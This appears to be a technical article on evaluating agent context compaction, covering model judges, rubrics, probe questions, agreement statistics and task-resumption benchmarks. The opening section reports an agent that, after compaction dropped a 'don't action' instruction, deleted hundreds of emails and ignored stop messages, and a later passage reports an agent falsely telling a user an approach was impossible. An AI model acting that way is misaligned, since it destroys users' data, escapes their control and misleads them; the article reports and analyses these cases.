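# Evaluating summaries and compressed context in LLM agents with model judges and human raters

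## What an agent's summary must preserve, and how its quality can be measured

Compaction replaces an AI agent's history with a shorter version, usually a written summary, from which the agent continues its work. Here, an agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, receives the results and picks the next step. Every step adds text, and on jobs that last for hours the history outgrows the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. The software around the model then has to shorten the history. The shorter version may lack something the job needs, and there is no settled way to check whether it does.

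The best-known failure happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction when that happened. It began trashing and archiving hundreds of messages. Her screenshot shows her typing "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW", while the commands kept running. To stop the agent, she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

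Henry Chandonnet reported the episode in Business Insider, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cites his report. Fortune (2026) drew part of its lesson from Yue's admission that moving from a toy list to a full inbox was a "rookie mistake". The diagnosis is also Yue's, and it is incomplete. A lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she sent the agent new messages telling it to stop. The mechanism does occur. In a controlled inbox experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Lost in Context Compaction*) later observed unapproved deletions after compaction and none before it.

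### How compaction works

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent program must resend everything each time. In *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), Earendil, the developer of the coding agent Pi, says each request contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, and the whole conversation so far, including every tool result. The model rejects any request that exceeds its context window. Resending a growing transcript also raises costs, because the total input grows with roughly the square of the number of turns (*Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, 2026), although providers discount text they have already processed.

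The program therefore shortens the history before the window is full. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where H is the history, ℓ(H) is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), L is the size of the window, and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses about 80%, or 160,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. The program then passes H to a *compactor*, the model or procedure that writes the shorter version. The compactor returns the *compacted context*, C(H), which replaces H in every later call.

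When Pi summarizes a conversation, it keeps the latest 20,000 tokens (about 5 to 20 turns) word for word and sends the older part to a model in a separate request. In that request, Pi instructs the model to act as a summarization assistant instead of a programmer and to write sections on the goal, progress and key decisions. Earendil compares the ideal summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next. The next call contains the system prompt, the tools, the summary, the recent turns and the user's next message.

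A long job is compacted many times, and from the second compaction on, the compactor works partly from its own earlier output. According to Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), Anthropic's software regenerates the full summary each time, while Factory, which sells a coding agent, summarizes only the newly removed part of the context and merges the result into a persistent summary. Neither method can recover a detail missing from the first summary unless that detail also exists outside the context.

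Agents lose more information when they summarize their context repeatedly. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) planted 20 unusual project requirements, such as Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, in an 88-turn conversation and then alternated summarizing with further work. After one compaction 91% of the requirements were intact, after two 62%, and after three 46%. The compression ratio rose from 9-fold to 31-fold over the same three compactions, so the decline reflects both repetition and heavier compression. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) ran agents on long tasks under three rules and found about one rule missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

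The shape of the decline is less clear. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that under repeated irreversible summarization, task errors grow faster than the number of compactions, because losses accumulate and a stored mistake skews what goes into the next summary. The rule counts look different, with the first compaction causing as much loss as the next nine combined. But they measure rules rather than failed tasks, and with only three rules to begin with, there are soon few left to lose.

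So far we have assumed that a person can read the summary, as with Pi, which stores its summaries as plain text. OpenAI offers developers a service that, when the token count crosses a threshold, returns an encrypted item carrying the earlier state forward. The documentation describes this item as opaque and not meant for human interpretation. Other methods replace text with learned vectors, or prune the model's internal memory of what it has processed. An evaluator can check a readable summary for a missing instruction, but can judge an opaque one only by what the agent does or answers next.

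### An invented inbox

Suppose Maya asks an agent to clear out her email. After three hours, the history contains eight facts and one standing instruction, and the program compacts it.

| What the history established | What the summary contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wants fewer than 500 messages left by Friday | The same | Kept |
| The agent has reviewed January to June | The same | Kept |
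| 312 shop newsletters are candidates for deletion | The same | Kept |
| The accountant's messages hold tax receipts and must stay | The same | Kept |
| Travel bookings now have their own folder | The same | Kept |
| The candidate list is at /home/maya/cleanup/candidates_v2.csv | "A candidate list exists" | Omission |
| Maya thinks the dispute with her landlord may be over and will check | "The landlord dispute is over" | Distortion |
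| One search timed out at 10:14 and worked on the second try | Nothing | Harmless cut |
| "Delete nothing until I confirm" | Nothing | Omission |

An *omission* is information that the source established and the summary lacks. Of the two in the table, the loss of Maya's instruction is more serious because the instruction existed only in the conversation, so no command can recover it. The agent can find the file again by listing the folder's contents. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that, in practice, compaction kept what the agents could re-read from disk but dropped some of the rules that they could not.

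An instruction like Maya's is a *side constraint*, a user's standing instruction about how to do the task. By Wang and colleagues' test, removing a side constraint changes the set of acceptable actions but not the goal. Because the goal is unchanged, nobody notices straight away that the constraint is missing. The agent in the table still has its goal and a plausible next step (delete 312 newsletters), so it will carry on smoothly.

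The landlord entry is a *distortion*: information that the summary states wrongly, adds, or presents as more settled than it was. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) looked for something close to this in 667 real summaries by OpenClaw's compactor, and labelled an entry unsupported if neither a tool's output nor the previous summary established it. At most 3.4% of exact identifiers were unsupported. Entries that require the compactor to reason are probably riskier, and OpenClaw's prompt also requires sections on decisions, open to-dos and pending requests. Only 20.5% of unsupported reasoning entries reappeared in the following summary, and 5.3% three summaries later. However, an agent can act on a wrong entry well before the next summary, for example by deleting a landlord's emails.

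Leaving out the timed-out search is, strictly speaking, also an omission, and it is harmless only if no later step needs the information. If the batch of July messages turns out to be bigger and searching it also fails, a line about the earlier time-out would have been useful.

### Why it is not like summarizing the news

The next model call acts on an agent's summary, usually without access to the original text, and what matters in that text depends on steps the agent has not yet taken. With a news summary, by contrast, an editor can decide what matters by reading the finished article, and readers can open the article if something seems to be missing.

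A survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compression for LLM Agents*, puts this as a formula. The value of an item e at time t is

U(e) = E[ Σ γ^(τ−t) · u_τ(e) ], summed over the steps τ from t onward,

where u_τ(e) is how useful the item is at step τ, γ is a discount that makes distant steps count for less, and E is the expectation over how the task may unfold. The compactor has to rank items by U without being able to observe it. The survey adds that agent histories mix kinds of text that tolerate paraphrase differently. A plan survives rewording, whereas a command or an error message often has to be exact. And later steps treat whatever is in the compacted context as fact, so a mistake does its damage some distance from where it arose.

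Developers deal with this by listing what a summary should keep. Factory wants a coding agent's summary to include the user's intent and stated requirements, a high-level account of what has happened, the files changed and tests run, and "breadcrumbs" such as file paths that the agent can use to fetch the rest. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and warns of details whose importance "only becomes apparent later". It advises tuning the compaction prompt for recall first, so that it captures everything relevant, and then trimming. These lists are sensible, but most of their items help the agent continue the task. A rule like Maya's would fit only under "requirements", if anywhere.

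### Reading the text and watching the agent

One way to evaluate Maya's summary is to inspect it. *Retention* is whether a named piece of information is still present in the compacted context, and a person or a program can check it item by item. *Model judges*, language models prompted to score or label another model's output, now do much of this work. A judge may get a *rubric*, a set of written criteria that describes what earns each score. For example, a rubric for accuracy could give 5 for no errors, 3 for minor errors and 0 for a fabricated account.

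The form of the question affects which errors a judge catches. In an *open check*, the judge sees the history and the summary and says whether anything is missing or wrong. In a *closed check*, the question names the item, such as "Does this summary still contain the instruction to delete nothing before Maya confirms?" Wang and colleagues measure retention with a closed check, asking GPT-5.4 for a yes or no on each constraint. Closed checks need an *answer key*, a list of facts or correct answers used to score a summary or a judge, and they miss anything left off that list. An open check needs no key, but the judge must notice without prompting that the summary omits something from a history of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

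Quality can instead be measured by the summary's effect on the agent. *Compliance* is whether the agent follows an earlier instruction after compaction, whether or not the summary kept it; for example, whether it waits for Maya or starts deleting. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) goes further and tests whether the agent completes the task. It takes a run in which an agent succeeded, compacts the history partway through, restores the files and the rest of the environment to their state at that point, and lets the agent resume. The score is the share of resumed runs that succeed. This method requires no reference summaries or hand labeling.

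A *probe* falls between the two approaches. It is a question put to the agent after compaction whose answer depends on the removed history, such as "Where did you save the candidate list?" Factory grades its compactors this way. GitHub Next's *Knowledge Compressor* compares compaction to MP3 and JPEG, which discard what people will not hear or see. Nobody quite knows which losses will affect a model, and a model asked directly may well make up an answer, so GitHub Next tests it with quiz questions instead. Probes also work on opaque compacted contexts.

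Scoring a summary's text and scoring its effect on the task can give conflicting results, in either direction. A check of the text marks Maya's summary down for the missing file path, though the agent may find the file in seconds. A check of the task that counts the messages remaining on Friday records a success even if the agent reached zero by deleting every message without permission.

The oldest automatic scores for summaries fail here for a simpler reason: they give a file path the same weight as the word "and". ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, normally one written by a person. Suppose the reference reads "The candidate list is in /home/maya/cleanup/candidates_v2.csv and covers January to June", and the summary reads "The candidate list is in the cleanup folder and covers January to June". If the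 path counts as one word, the summary contains 10 of the reference's 11 words, a recall of 91%, but it is missing the path, which the agent could not have guessed. Factory makes this objection to overlap scores in general, though it reports no ROUGE scores for its own data. Agent sessions also seldom come with a reference summary.

### Measuring agreement

Model judges and human raters both need checking, usually by comparing them with each other. *Percent agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. *Correlation* suits graded scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether one rater's scores rise with the other's. It ignores constant differences, so a judge that always scores one point higher than a human has a correlation of 1 with that human but 0% agreement.

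*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a judge gives a score and the true label is yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed summary gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the study of OpenClaw's summaries, the automatic scorer separated supported from unsupported entries with an AUROC of 0.905 against annotated labels, so it ranked about nine pairs in ten correctly. A good AUROC does not determine which cut-off score should separate the two labels. With the cut-off that *Prune the Summary, Not the History* used, the scorer called too many entries unsupported, so the 3.4% above is an upper bound.

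Percent agreement flatters raters when one label is common, as "sound" tends to be. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90% of summaries sound and agree on 90% of cases. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "sound" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "flawed" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

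Out of 100 summaries, the numbers look like this:

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: flawed | 5 | 5 |

B caught five of the ten summaries that A found flawed. If A is a human whose labels count as the truth and B is a model judge, then B's *detection rate*, the share of flawed summaries that it flags, is 50%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound summaries that it flags, is 5 in 90, or about 6%. A judge that called every summary sound would also agree with A 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero and it would miss every lost instruction.

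Practitioners disagree about which of these measurements to trust most. Some think a model judge with a good rubric can grade compacted contexts, or the agent's answers to probes about them, reliably enough and at a larger scale than any other method. Others think a summary is only as good as what the agent does with it, so they would test it by letting the agent resume and checking whether it finishes the task. A third group treats human raters as the standard, because they think only people can say what the user needed, and trusts an automatic score only if it agrees with the raters.

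## The case for grading with a rubric and a model judge

The main appeal of a model judge is that it can grade a compacted context in seconds. *CompAct-Bench* has to run the agent to the end of the task for every summary it tests, whereas a judge needs only text and a model call or two. The judge's result is also more specific. If an agent working from Maya's summary fails, the developer learns only that it failed. A judge with a rubric could report that the goal and the progress survived, that a file path is missing and that the landlord entry is wrong, with a reason for each score (although model judges are known to be weak at detecting omissions). The developer would then know which part of the compaction prompt to change.

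Model judges are cheap enough to check an agent's work as it runs, whereas paying people to do so at every step would probably be impractical. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found only one, Google's Gemini CLI, that validated its own compaction. After each summary, Gemini CLI runs a "Probe" turn in which the model checks whether the summary lost anything critical. This adds one model call per compaction. *AutoCompact* (2026) relies on a judge much more heavily. While an agent works through training tasks, the judge reviews its decisions to compact, its summaries and its actions after compaction, and replaces flawed ones with corrected versions before they take effect. This produced 1,052 corrected runs for the agent to learn from.

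### Where the method comes from

Researchers were using questions to test summaries before anyone needed to compact an agent's history. QAGS, a metric that Alex Wang, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis published in 2020, generates questions from a summary and checks whether the answers are in the source. This exposes distortions but not omissions, because if a summary leaves out Maya's instruction, QAGS generates no question about it. Questions that measure coverage have to come from the source.

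Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, dropped the questions and had GPT-4 fill in a form. Their prompt described the task and one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model wrote its own evaluation steps, read the article and the summary, and gave a score. Models tend to return the same whole number again and again, so the researchers took an average weighted by probability:

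score = Σ p(s) · s, summed over the possible scores s,

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives score s. A model that is 60% likely to answer 4 and 40% likely to answer 3 yields a score of 3.6.

On a set of news summaries with human ratings, GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ones, compared with 0.474 for UniEval, the best earlier metric, and 0.192 for the single-word version of ROUGE. In a second test, on factual consistency, GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.631 on summaries that stay close to the article's wording and 0.558 on summaries that rephrase it, while QAGS reached 0.545 and 0.175. The result for rephrased text probably matters more for agents, whose summaries condense tens of thousands of tokens into a page or two. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement with human raters, and GPT-4 scored model-written summaries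 above human-written ones even where people preferred the human-written ones.

The usual justification for model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named scalability and explainability as the two advantages, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with those of 58 expert labelers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 60% of the time when it graded answers one by one, compared with 63% agreement among the experts and 33% for random votes.

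The explanations had some value. When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them the model's explanation. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, although a fluent explanation can persuade someone to change a correct vote. Zheng and colleagues also found that a model judges much better when given a reference answer. On math questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

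### Factory's evaluation

In December 2025, Factory applied this approach to compaction. It took 36,611 messages from real software engineering sessions, whose users had opted into a research program, and compacted the same stretches of conversation with its own method, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Factory sells its method as part of its coding agent and includes the results in its product documentation.

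At each compaction point, Factory wrote four probes from the removed history. A recall probe is about a fact ("What was the original error message?"), an artifact probe about the files that the agent changed, a continuation probe about the next step, and a decision probe about what the user and the agent had settled. An agent answered from the compacted context, and GPT-5.2 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. The judge received the question, the answer, the compacted context and, "when available", the correct answer. Factory did not tell it which method lay behind the answer. Each dimension has two or three criteria, with wording for scores of 0, 3 and 5. One criterion from each, slightly shortened:

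| Dimension | Criterion | 0 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are facts, file paths and technical details correct? | Completely incorrect or fabricated | Mostly accurate, minor errors | Perfectly accurate |
| Context awareness | Does the answer reflect the current state of the conversation? | No awareness | General awareness with gaps | Full awareness |
| Artifact trail | Does the agent know which files it modified, and how? | No knowledge | Good knowledge of most changes | Perfect knowledge of all changes |
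| Completeness | Does the answer address all parts of the question? | Ignores most parts | Addresses most parts | Addresses all parts thoroughly |
| Continuity | Can the agent continue without fetching information again? | Must fetch everything again | Minimal fetching | Continues seamlessly |
| Instruction following | Does the answer follow the requested format? | Ignores it | Generally follows it | Follows it perfectly |

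Factory's worked example is a debugging session of 178 messages and 89,000 tokens. A user had reported a 401 error, the code for a failed login, at the endpoint /api/auth/login. The agent traced the problem to an expired connection to Redis, the database that held the login sessions. After compaction, the probe was a request for the original error code and endpoint.

Working from Factory's summary, the agent gave the error code and the endpoint, named the Redis connection as the cause, and scored 4.8. With Anthropic's summary, it recalled a 401 error on "the authentication endpoint" and a problem with session storage, and scored 3.9. With OpenAI's compacted context, it said that logins had been failing and that it had found "some configuration problems", and scored 3.2.

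The scores clearly put the answers in the right order, and a developer can see from the answers what each method lost. The scores are harder to defend as absolute ratings. The answer from OpenAI's compacted context scored above 3, which Factory's general scale defines as adequate with minor issues, even though it contains neither of the two items requested in the probe.

These are the results, with one column added at the end:

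| Method | Accuracy | Context | Artifact | Completeness | Continuity | Instruction | Published overall | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.04 | 4.01 | 2.45 | 4.44 | 3.80 | 4.99 | 3.70 | 3.96 |
| Anthropic | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.33 | 4.37 | 3.67 | 4.95 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| OpenAI | 3.43 | 3.64 | 2.19 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 4.92 | 3.35 | 3.72 |

### Problems with Factory's results

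The published overall scores do not follow from the published dimensions. Factory describes them as unweighted averages of the six dimensions, but for its own method that comes to

(4.04 + 4.01 + 2.45 + 4.44 + 3.80 + 4.99) / 6 = 23.73 / 6 ≈ 3.96,

and it published 3.70. The other two totals are also too low, by 0.33 and 0.37. With plain averages the order stays the same, but Factory's lead over Anthropic shrinks from 0.26 to about 0.19, and its lead over OpenAI from 0.35 to about 0.24.

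One possible innocent explanation is that Factory averaged the scores within each answer and then across answers. Because the judge's rubric depends on the type of probe, dimensions that applied to more probes would then count for more. This is a guess, and Factory's description of the calculation does not mention it.

The judge may also mark answers down for leaving out information that nobody asked for. In the sample of its output, which covers the best of the three login answers, three of the four criteria shown get a 5. The fourth gets a 4 because the answer "does not enumerate all files examined", although nobody had asked about files and Factory had instructed the judge to focus on what is in the response and not on "what could have been included". One lost point hardly matters here, but Factory reports grading the answers to all four probes across all six dimensions. If GPT-5.2 regularly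 marked down recall and decision answers for not listing files, the low artifact scores partly reflect what the questions were about. Factory's conclusion that artifact tracking is an unsolved problem would then be less secure than a top score of 2.45 suggests.

It is also unclear how much the judge could verify. It had no correct answer to compare against, only the compacted context, so it would not catch a distortion in the summary. Suppose the summary wrongly says that Maya's landlord dispute is over. If her agent repeats the claim, the answer looks accurate because it matches the summary. OpenAI's compacted context is opaque, and Factory does not explain how much of it GPT-5.2 could interpret.

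Instruction following is close to the maximum for all three methods, so it barely distinguishes them. Factory presents this dimension as a way to catch lost requirements, such as "only modify the auth module". But an agent answering a probe question modifies nothing, so it has little opportunity to break such a rule. Maya's agent could lose her instruction, answer all four probes in the right format, and score 5. The continuation probe ("What should we do next?") comes closest to exposing the loss, but a judge given only the summary would rate "delete the 312 newsletters" as a sensible reply.

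Factory gives no confidence intervals for the size of the differences. The sample is smaller than the 36,611 messages because the unit of comparison is the compaction point. There were "hundreds" of these, and some presumably came from the same session. Factory states that the differences hold across task types and session lengths but does not publish the breakdown.

The compacted contexts also differed in length. Factory's method kept 1.4% of the original tokens and OpenAI's kept 0.7%, so Factory's summaries were twice as long, though Factory describes the difference as retaining about 0.7% more. At those rates, the login session would shrink to about 1,250 tokens with Factory's method and 620 with OpenAI's. Anthropic's method kept 1.3%, so comparing it with Factory's is fairer, and Factory leads by 0.19 on plain averages.

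Factory also had some influence over what the test rewarded. Its summary template has sections for the session's intent, file changes, decisions and next steps, and three of the four probe types in its test are about files, decisions and next steps. This overlap favors Factory's product, though it need not reflect bad intent, since a company that thinks these things matter will naturally build them into both its product and its test.

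To support the judge's reliability, Factory cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. That figure comes from a different model choosing between chatbot answers, with ties left out. Agreement also varied with the difference in quality between the chatbots, from about 70% for similar ones to near 100% for very different ones, and the three compaction methods look similar. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4, so its agreement with people on Factory's task may well be higher, but Factory does not report measuring this.

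The claim that Factory's summaries retain more technical detail seems plausible. They lead on accuracy by 0.30 and 0.61, and the login answers are consistent with the claim. The overall ranking is much less certain, and it may make little difference to the work that agents complete. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* compared strategies on long tasks and found that none consistently beat the default of having the model summarize its own history.

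### Using the probes to test one's own compactor

The probe method looks better in a more modest role, as a check on changes to a compaction prompt. Nous Research's *hermes-compression-eval* adapts Factory's four probe types and six dimensions for the compactor in its own agent, Hermes, but deliberately leaves out the "scoreboard framing". A developer edits the prompt, reruns the test and compares the score on each dimension with a saved baseline. Nous Research says that before this, once a change had passed the software tests, developers had no sign of a bad summary until a user ran into one.

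The test has three recorded sessions (building a feature, debugging and setting up a configuration) with 10 or 11 probes each. Each probe takes one model call to answer and one to grade, so a full run uses about 60 calls. Scores vary from run to run, and Nous Research advises against using the test as an automatic gate on code changes.

Comparing two versions of one compactor avoids several of the problems above. If the judge always scores half a point too high, the error cancels out, but errors that depend on the text may not. For example, an edit that makes summaries longer may raise their scores because judges tend to favor longer text. Using the same model to compact and judge, as Nous Research's example command does with GPT-5.4 mini, may also introduce text-dependent errors. Thirty-odd probes from three sessions can reveal a serious regression but are unlikely to settle a difference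 as small as Factory's lead over Anthropic.

### Marking answers right or wrong

A rubric doesn't have to give partial credit. *GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) allows only two grades, correct and incorrect. An answer is correct only if it contains everything the question requests and has no material error. By that standard, the login answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's compacted contexts would both fail, since neither gives the endpoint.

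Their benchmark has 2,571 questions about 281 texts, grouped under 500 goals. The compactor receives a text, a goal and a token budget, but not the questions. One fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then answers each question from the compacted text alone, and the same model grades the answers using both the original text and a reference answer. This fixes the main gap in Factory's setup, where the judge might have neither. The questions also test the text, since the model answered 99.4% correctly with the full text and 6.5% with no text.

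The researchers report *micro accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly, and *macro accuracy*, the share of goals for which every question was answered correctly. When compactors could keep 10% of the text, the two best, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, reached micro accuracies of 57.4% and 56.4%, but their macro accuracy was 14.8%. Macro accuracy seems closer to what an agent needs, because an agent that has four of the five facts required for a step may still get the step wrong. Factory's averages cannot show how often that happens.

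Each goal has about five questions, so if every question independently had a 57% chance of being answered correctly, only about 6% of goals would pass. The actual pass rate is more than twice that, so the losses must be concentrated in some texts, while others come through compaction nearly intact. An average over all questions doesn't show this either.

The benchmark also shows how much a compactor gains from knowing what the questions will be about. In a smaller experiment with the same 10% budget, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 57% when given the right goal, 27% with no goal and 20% with a different goal for the same text. This is relevant to Factory's result because a template with sections for files, decisions and next steps gives the compactor similar advance notice.

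To check the judge, the researchers graded 114 answers by hand and agreed with it on 112, or 98%. This is direct evidence of how well the judge does its task, and Factory has no such evidence. But the task is easy, since comparing an answer with a reference takes less judgment than scoring "context awareness" from 0 to 5. The researchers do not split the 114 answers by grade, so readers cannot work out how many of the wrong ones the judge caught. Judging by the steps in the published percentages, only 28 of the benchmark's 500 goals come from agent runs, and the rest come from documents, meetings and code.

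Even a reliable answer key covers only the questions someone thought to write. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, collected users' complaints about compaction and concluded that a retention probe "cannot see most of what users report". Users describe agents that drift from a plan, revive approaches they had rejected, or act on proposals still awaiting approval, sometimes with all the relevant facts still in context. In the case Woolford and Suzuki studied, a coding agent had settled on a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After its first compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. A decision probe could in principle catch this, but the agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, so someone writing probes from the visible conversation might not have known to ask about it.

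### Grading the summary directly

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, skipped the questions and had a judge read the summaries. They had used reinforcement learning to train a coding model to write its own summaries while it worked, and they wanted to know whether those summaries were better than the ones from a model trained without compaction. Claude Opus 5 scored both on five criteria from 0 to 5:

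| Criterion | What the judge assesses | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fidelity | Task requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria are accurate | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current-state fidelity | The state of the code, tests and remaining work is accurate | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failure-history fidelity | Key failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches are present | 3.38 | 3.48 |
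| Next-step validity | Next steps are correct, specific and executable | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Continuation usefulness | The summary prevents repeated work and helps the agent make progress | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Total | | 3.30 | 3.52 |

This rubric suits agents better than Factory's. It covers constraints under requirement fidelity, so a judge could mark down a summary that omits "delete nothing until I confirm". The judge receives the whole run, including the work before the summary, and can check each claim against what happened. It has to cite evidence for every score and can return "N/A" when there is too little evidence. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore length and not to penalize a summary for omitting what the agent still has word for word in its last two turns.

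The comparison covers 79 samples from a set of 200 coding tasks, and the judge scored each sample three times. Here the totals do equal the plain averages. The difference is 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 0.420, so the improvement is probably real but could be negligible. Repeating the scoring evens out random variation in the judge but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes. Li and colleagues report no comparison with human raters. The share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%, which suggests that much of the gain came from fewer bad summaries.

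Li and colleagues also report that the better-scoring model completed more tasks. Where both models had compacted, CompactionRL succeeded on 38.10% and the other model on 28.57%. This is only weak evidence that the rubric measures something useful. The percentages fit 8 and 6 successes out of 21, or a multiple of those numbers, so the gap may be only two tasks. Training also changed how the model writes code as well as how it summarizes, and either could explain the extra successes. The judge had also read what the agent did after the summary. It was told to use that part only to score continuation usefulness, but reading a run that went wrong may have made it more critical of the summary in general.

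The rubric is more convincing as a diagnostic tool, since a pass rate records a failure without the reason for it. Among the low-scoring summaries, Li and colleagues found some that misdiagnosed a test failure, some that presented a temporary debugging choice as the final solution, and some that marked the work complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. In one run, the summary listed an old database failure as current even though a later test had succeeded. The agent went on debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

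Even so, Li and colleagues rewarded their model only for completing the task, not for its summary scores, because they argued that hand-designed metrics "may not reflect which details are useful for continuation". *AutoCompact* used the judge's corrections to start training, but then also switched to task success as the only reward.

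## The case for measuring whether the agent can finish its task

A summary of an agent's history is meant to let the agent continue its task, so the natural measure of the summary is whether the agent succeeds at the remaining work. Li and colleagues used this measure as their training reward. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict what information the agent will need, as they would when writing a rubric or a list of probes.

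Counting the facts a summary retains can miss differences that affect whether the agent finishes its task, as one example from *CompAct-Bench* illustrates. An agent had to find an article with seven authors about a clinical trial that excluded 63 applicants, then name the author who had taken responsibility for it. Early on, it found an article that matched the 63 exclusions but had eight authors, and rejected it. Twelve models each summarized this history, and all twelve summaries mention the eight authors. Three treat the article as ruled out, and one just notes the mismatch. The agent found the right person from each of these four summaries. The other eight leave open whether the article might fit. From these, the agent succeeded three times and ran out of actions five times, often after rechecking the article it had already rejected.

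All twelve summaries would get full marks on a check of whether they retained the author count. This is a single task, which the researchers picked for its clarity. If the wording made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance of all four of those summaries being among the seven successes. But "may be wrong" and "set aside" could plausibly lead an agent to act differently.

### Cutting a successful run in two

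*CompAct-Bench*, which researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University published in November 2026, is the most direct test of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect tasks that an agent solves in three out of three runs, so that a later failure is unlikely to mean that the task was too hard. There are 200: 79 web-research questions from BrowseComp, 96 software bugs from SWE-bench, and 25 office tasks from Tencent's internal CompanyBench.
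2. They take one successful run of T actions and cut it after action b, which lies 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Each task gets only one cut.
3. A compactor shortens the history before the cut to 10% of its length in characters. Models seldom hit a length target at the first attempt, so the software asks for further revisions until the summary is within 3% of the target or the model has had 30 tries. The average was between 5 and 12 calls per summary, depending on the model.
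4. The software replays the recorded commands to restore the files to their state at the cut. Web research has no files to restore.
5. A fixed agent (Claude Opus 4.8 for research and coding, GPT-5.5 Codex for office work) receives the original task, the summary and an instruction to continue. It may take at most T − b actions, the number that the original run had left.
6. The run counts as a success if the agent finishes within that limit and the source benchmark's own grader accepts the result.

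Only the compactor varies, so differences in success come from the summaries, apart from random variation. The agent completed 68.5% of tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the compactor, the highest rate. The average over twelve compactors was 56.7%, and the lowest was 46.0%.

The researchers also ran the agent with no summary, giving it only the task and the restored files. This turns out to be essential for interpreting the rest of the results:

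| Tasks completed | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Research, with summary (average) | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, with summary (average) | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

When the agent worked from a summary, it did worse at research and better at coding the later the cut came. *CompAct-Bench* attributes this to where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent writes its progress into the repository, where it survives compaction, while a research agent's candidates, dead ends and half-checked leads exist only in the context. Coding agents that had edited at least one file before the cut later succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that had not. With neither a summary nor the earlier edits, the coding agent succeeded only 15.6% of the time at the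 late cut.

In the research tasks, success without a summary falls at later cuts by about as much as success with one (19.5 points against 18.3), presumably because the agent has fewer actions left in which to start over. The decline with a summary therefore doesn't show that compactors do worse on longer searches. The summary adds 26 or 27 points at every cut. In the coding tasks, it adds about 14 points at the two later cuts. At the first cut, success is 2.7 points lower with a summary, a difference of less than one task out of 33.

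The coding histories are also much shorter than anything a real agent would compact. A complete coding run averages 8,800 tokens, and at the early cut the compactor had to reduce about 2,300 tokens to a tenth of their length. Claude Code starts compacting at about 160,000 tokens. The office tasks are closer to that, averaging 122,800 tokens per run, but 25 tasks are too few for a reliable result.

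### The missing control

After compaction, the agent failed 43% of the tasks, though it had solved all of them before. We don't know how many of these failures compaction caused, because *CompAct-Bench* has no run in which the agent resumes from the cut with its full history and the same limit on actions.

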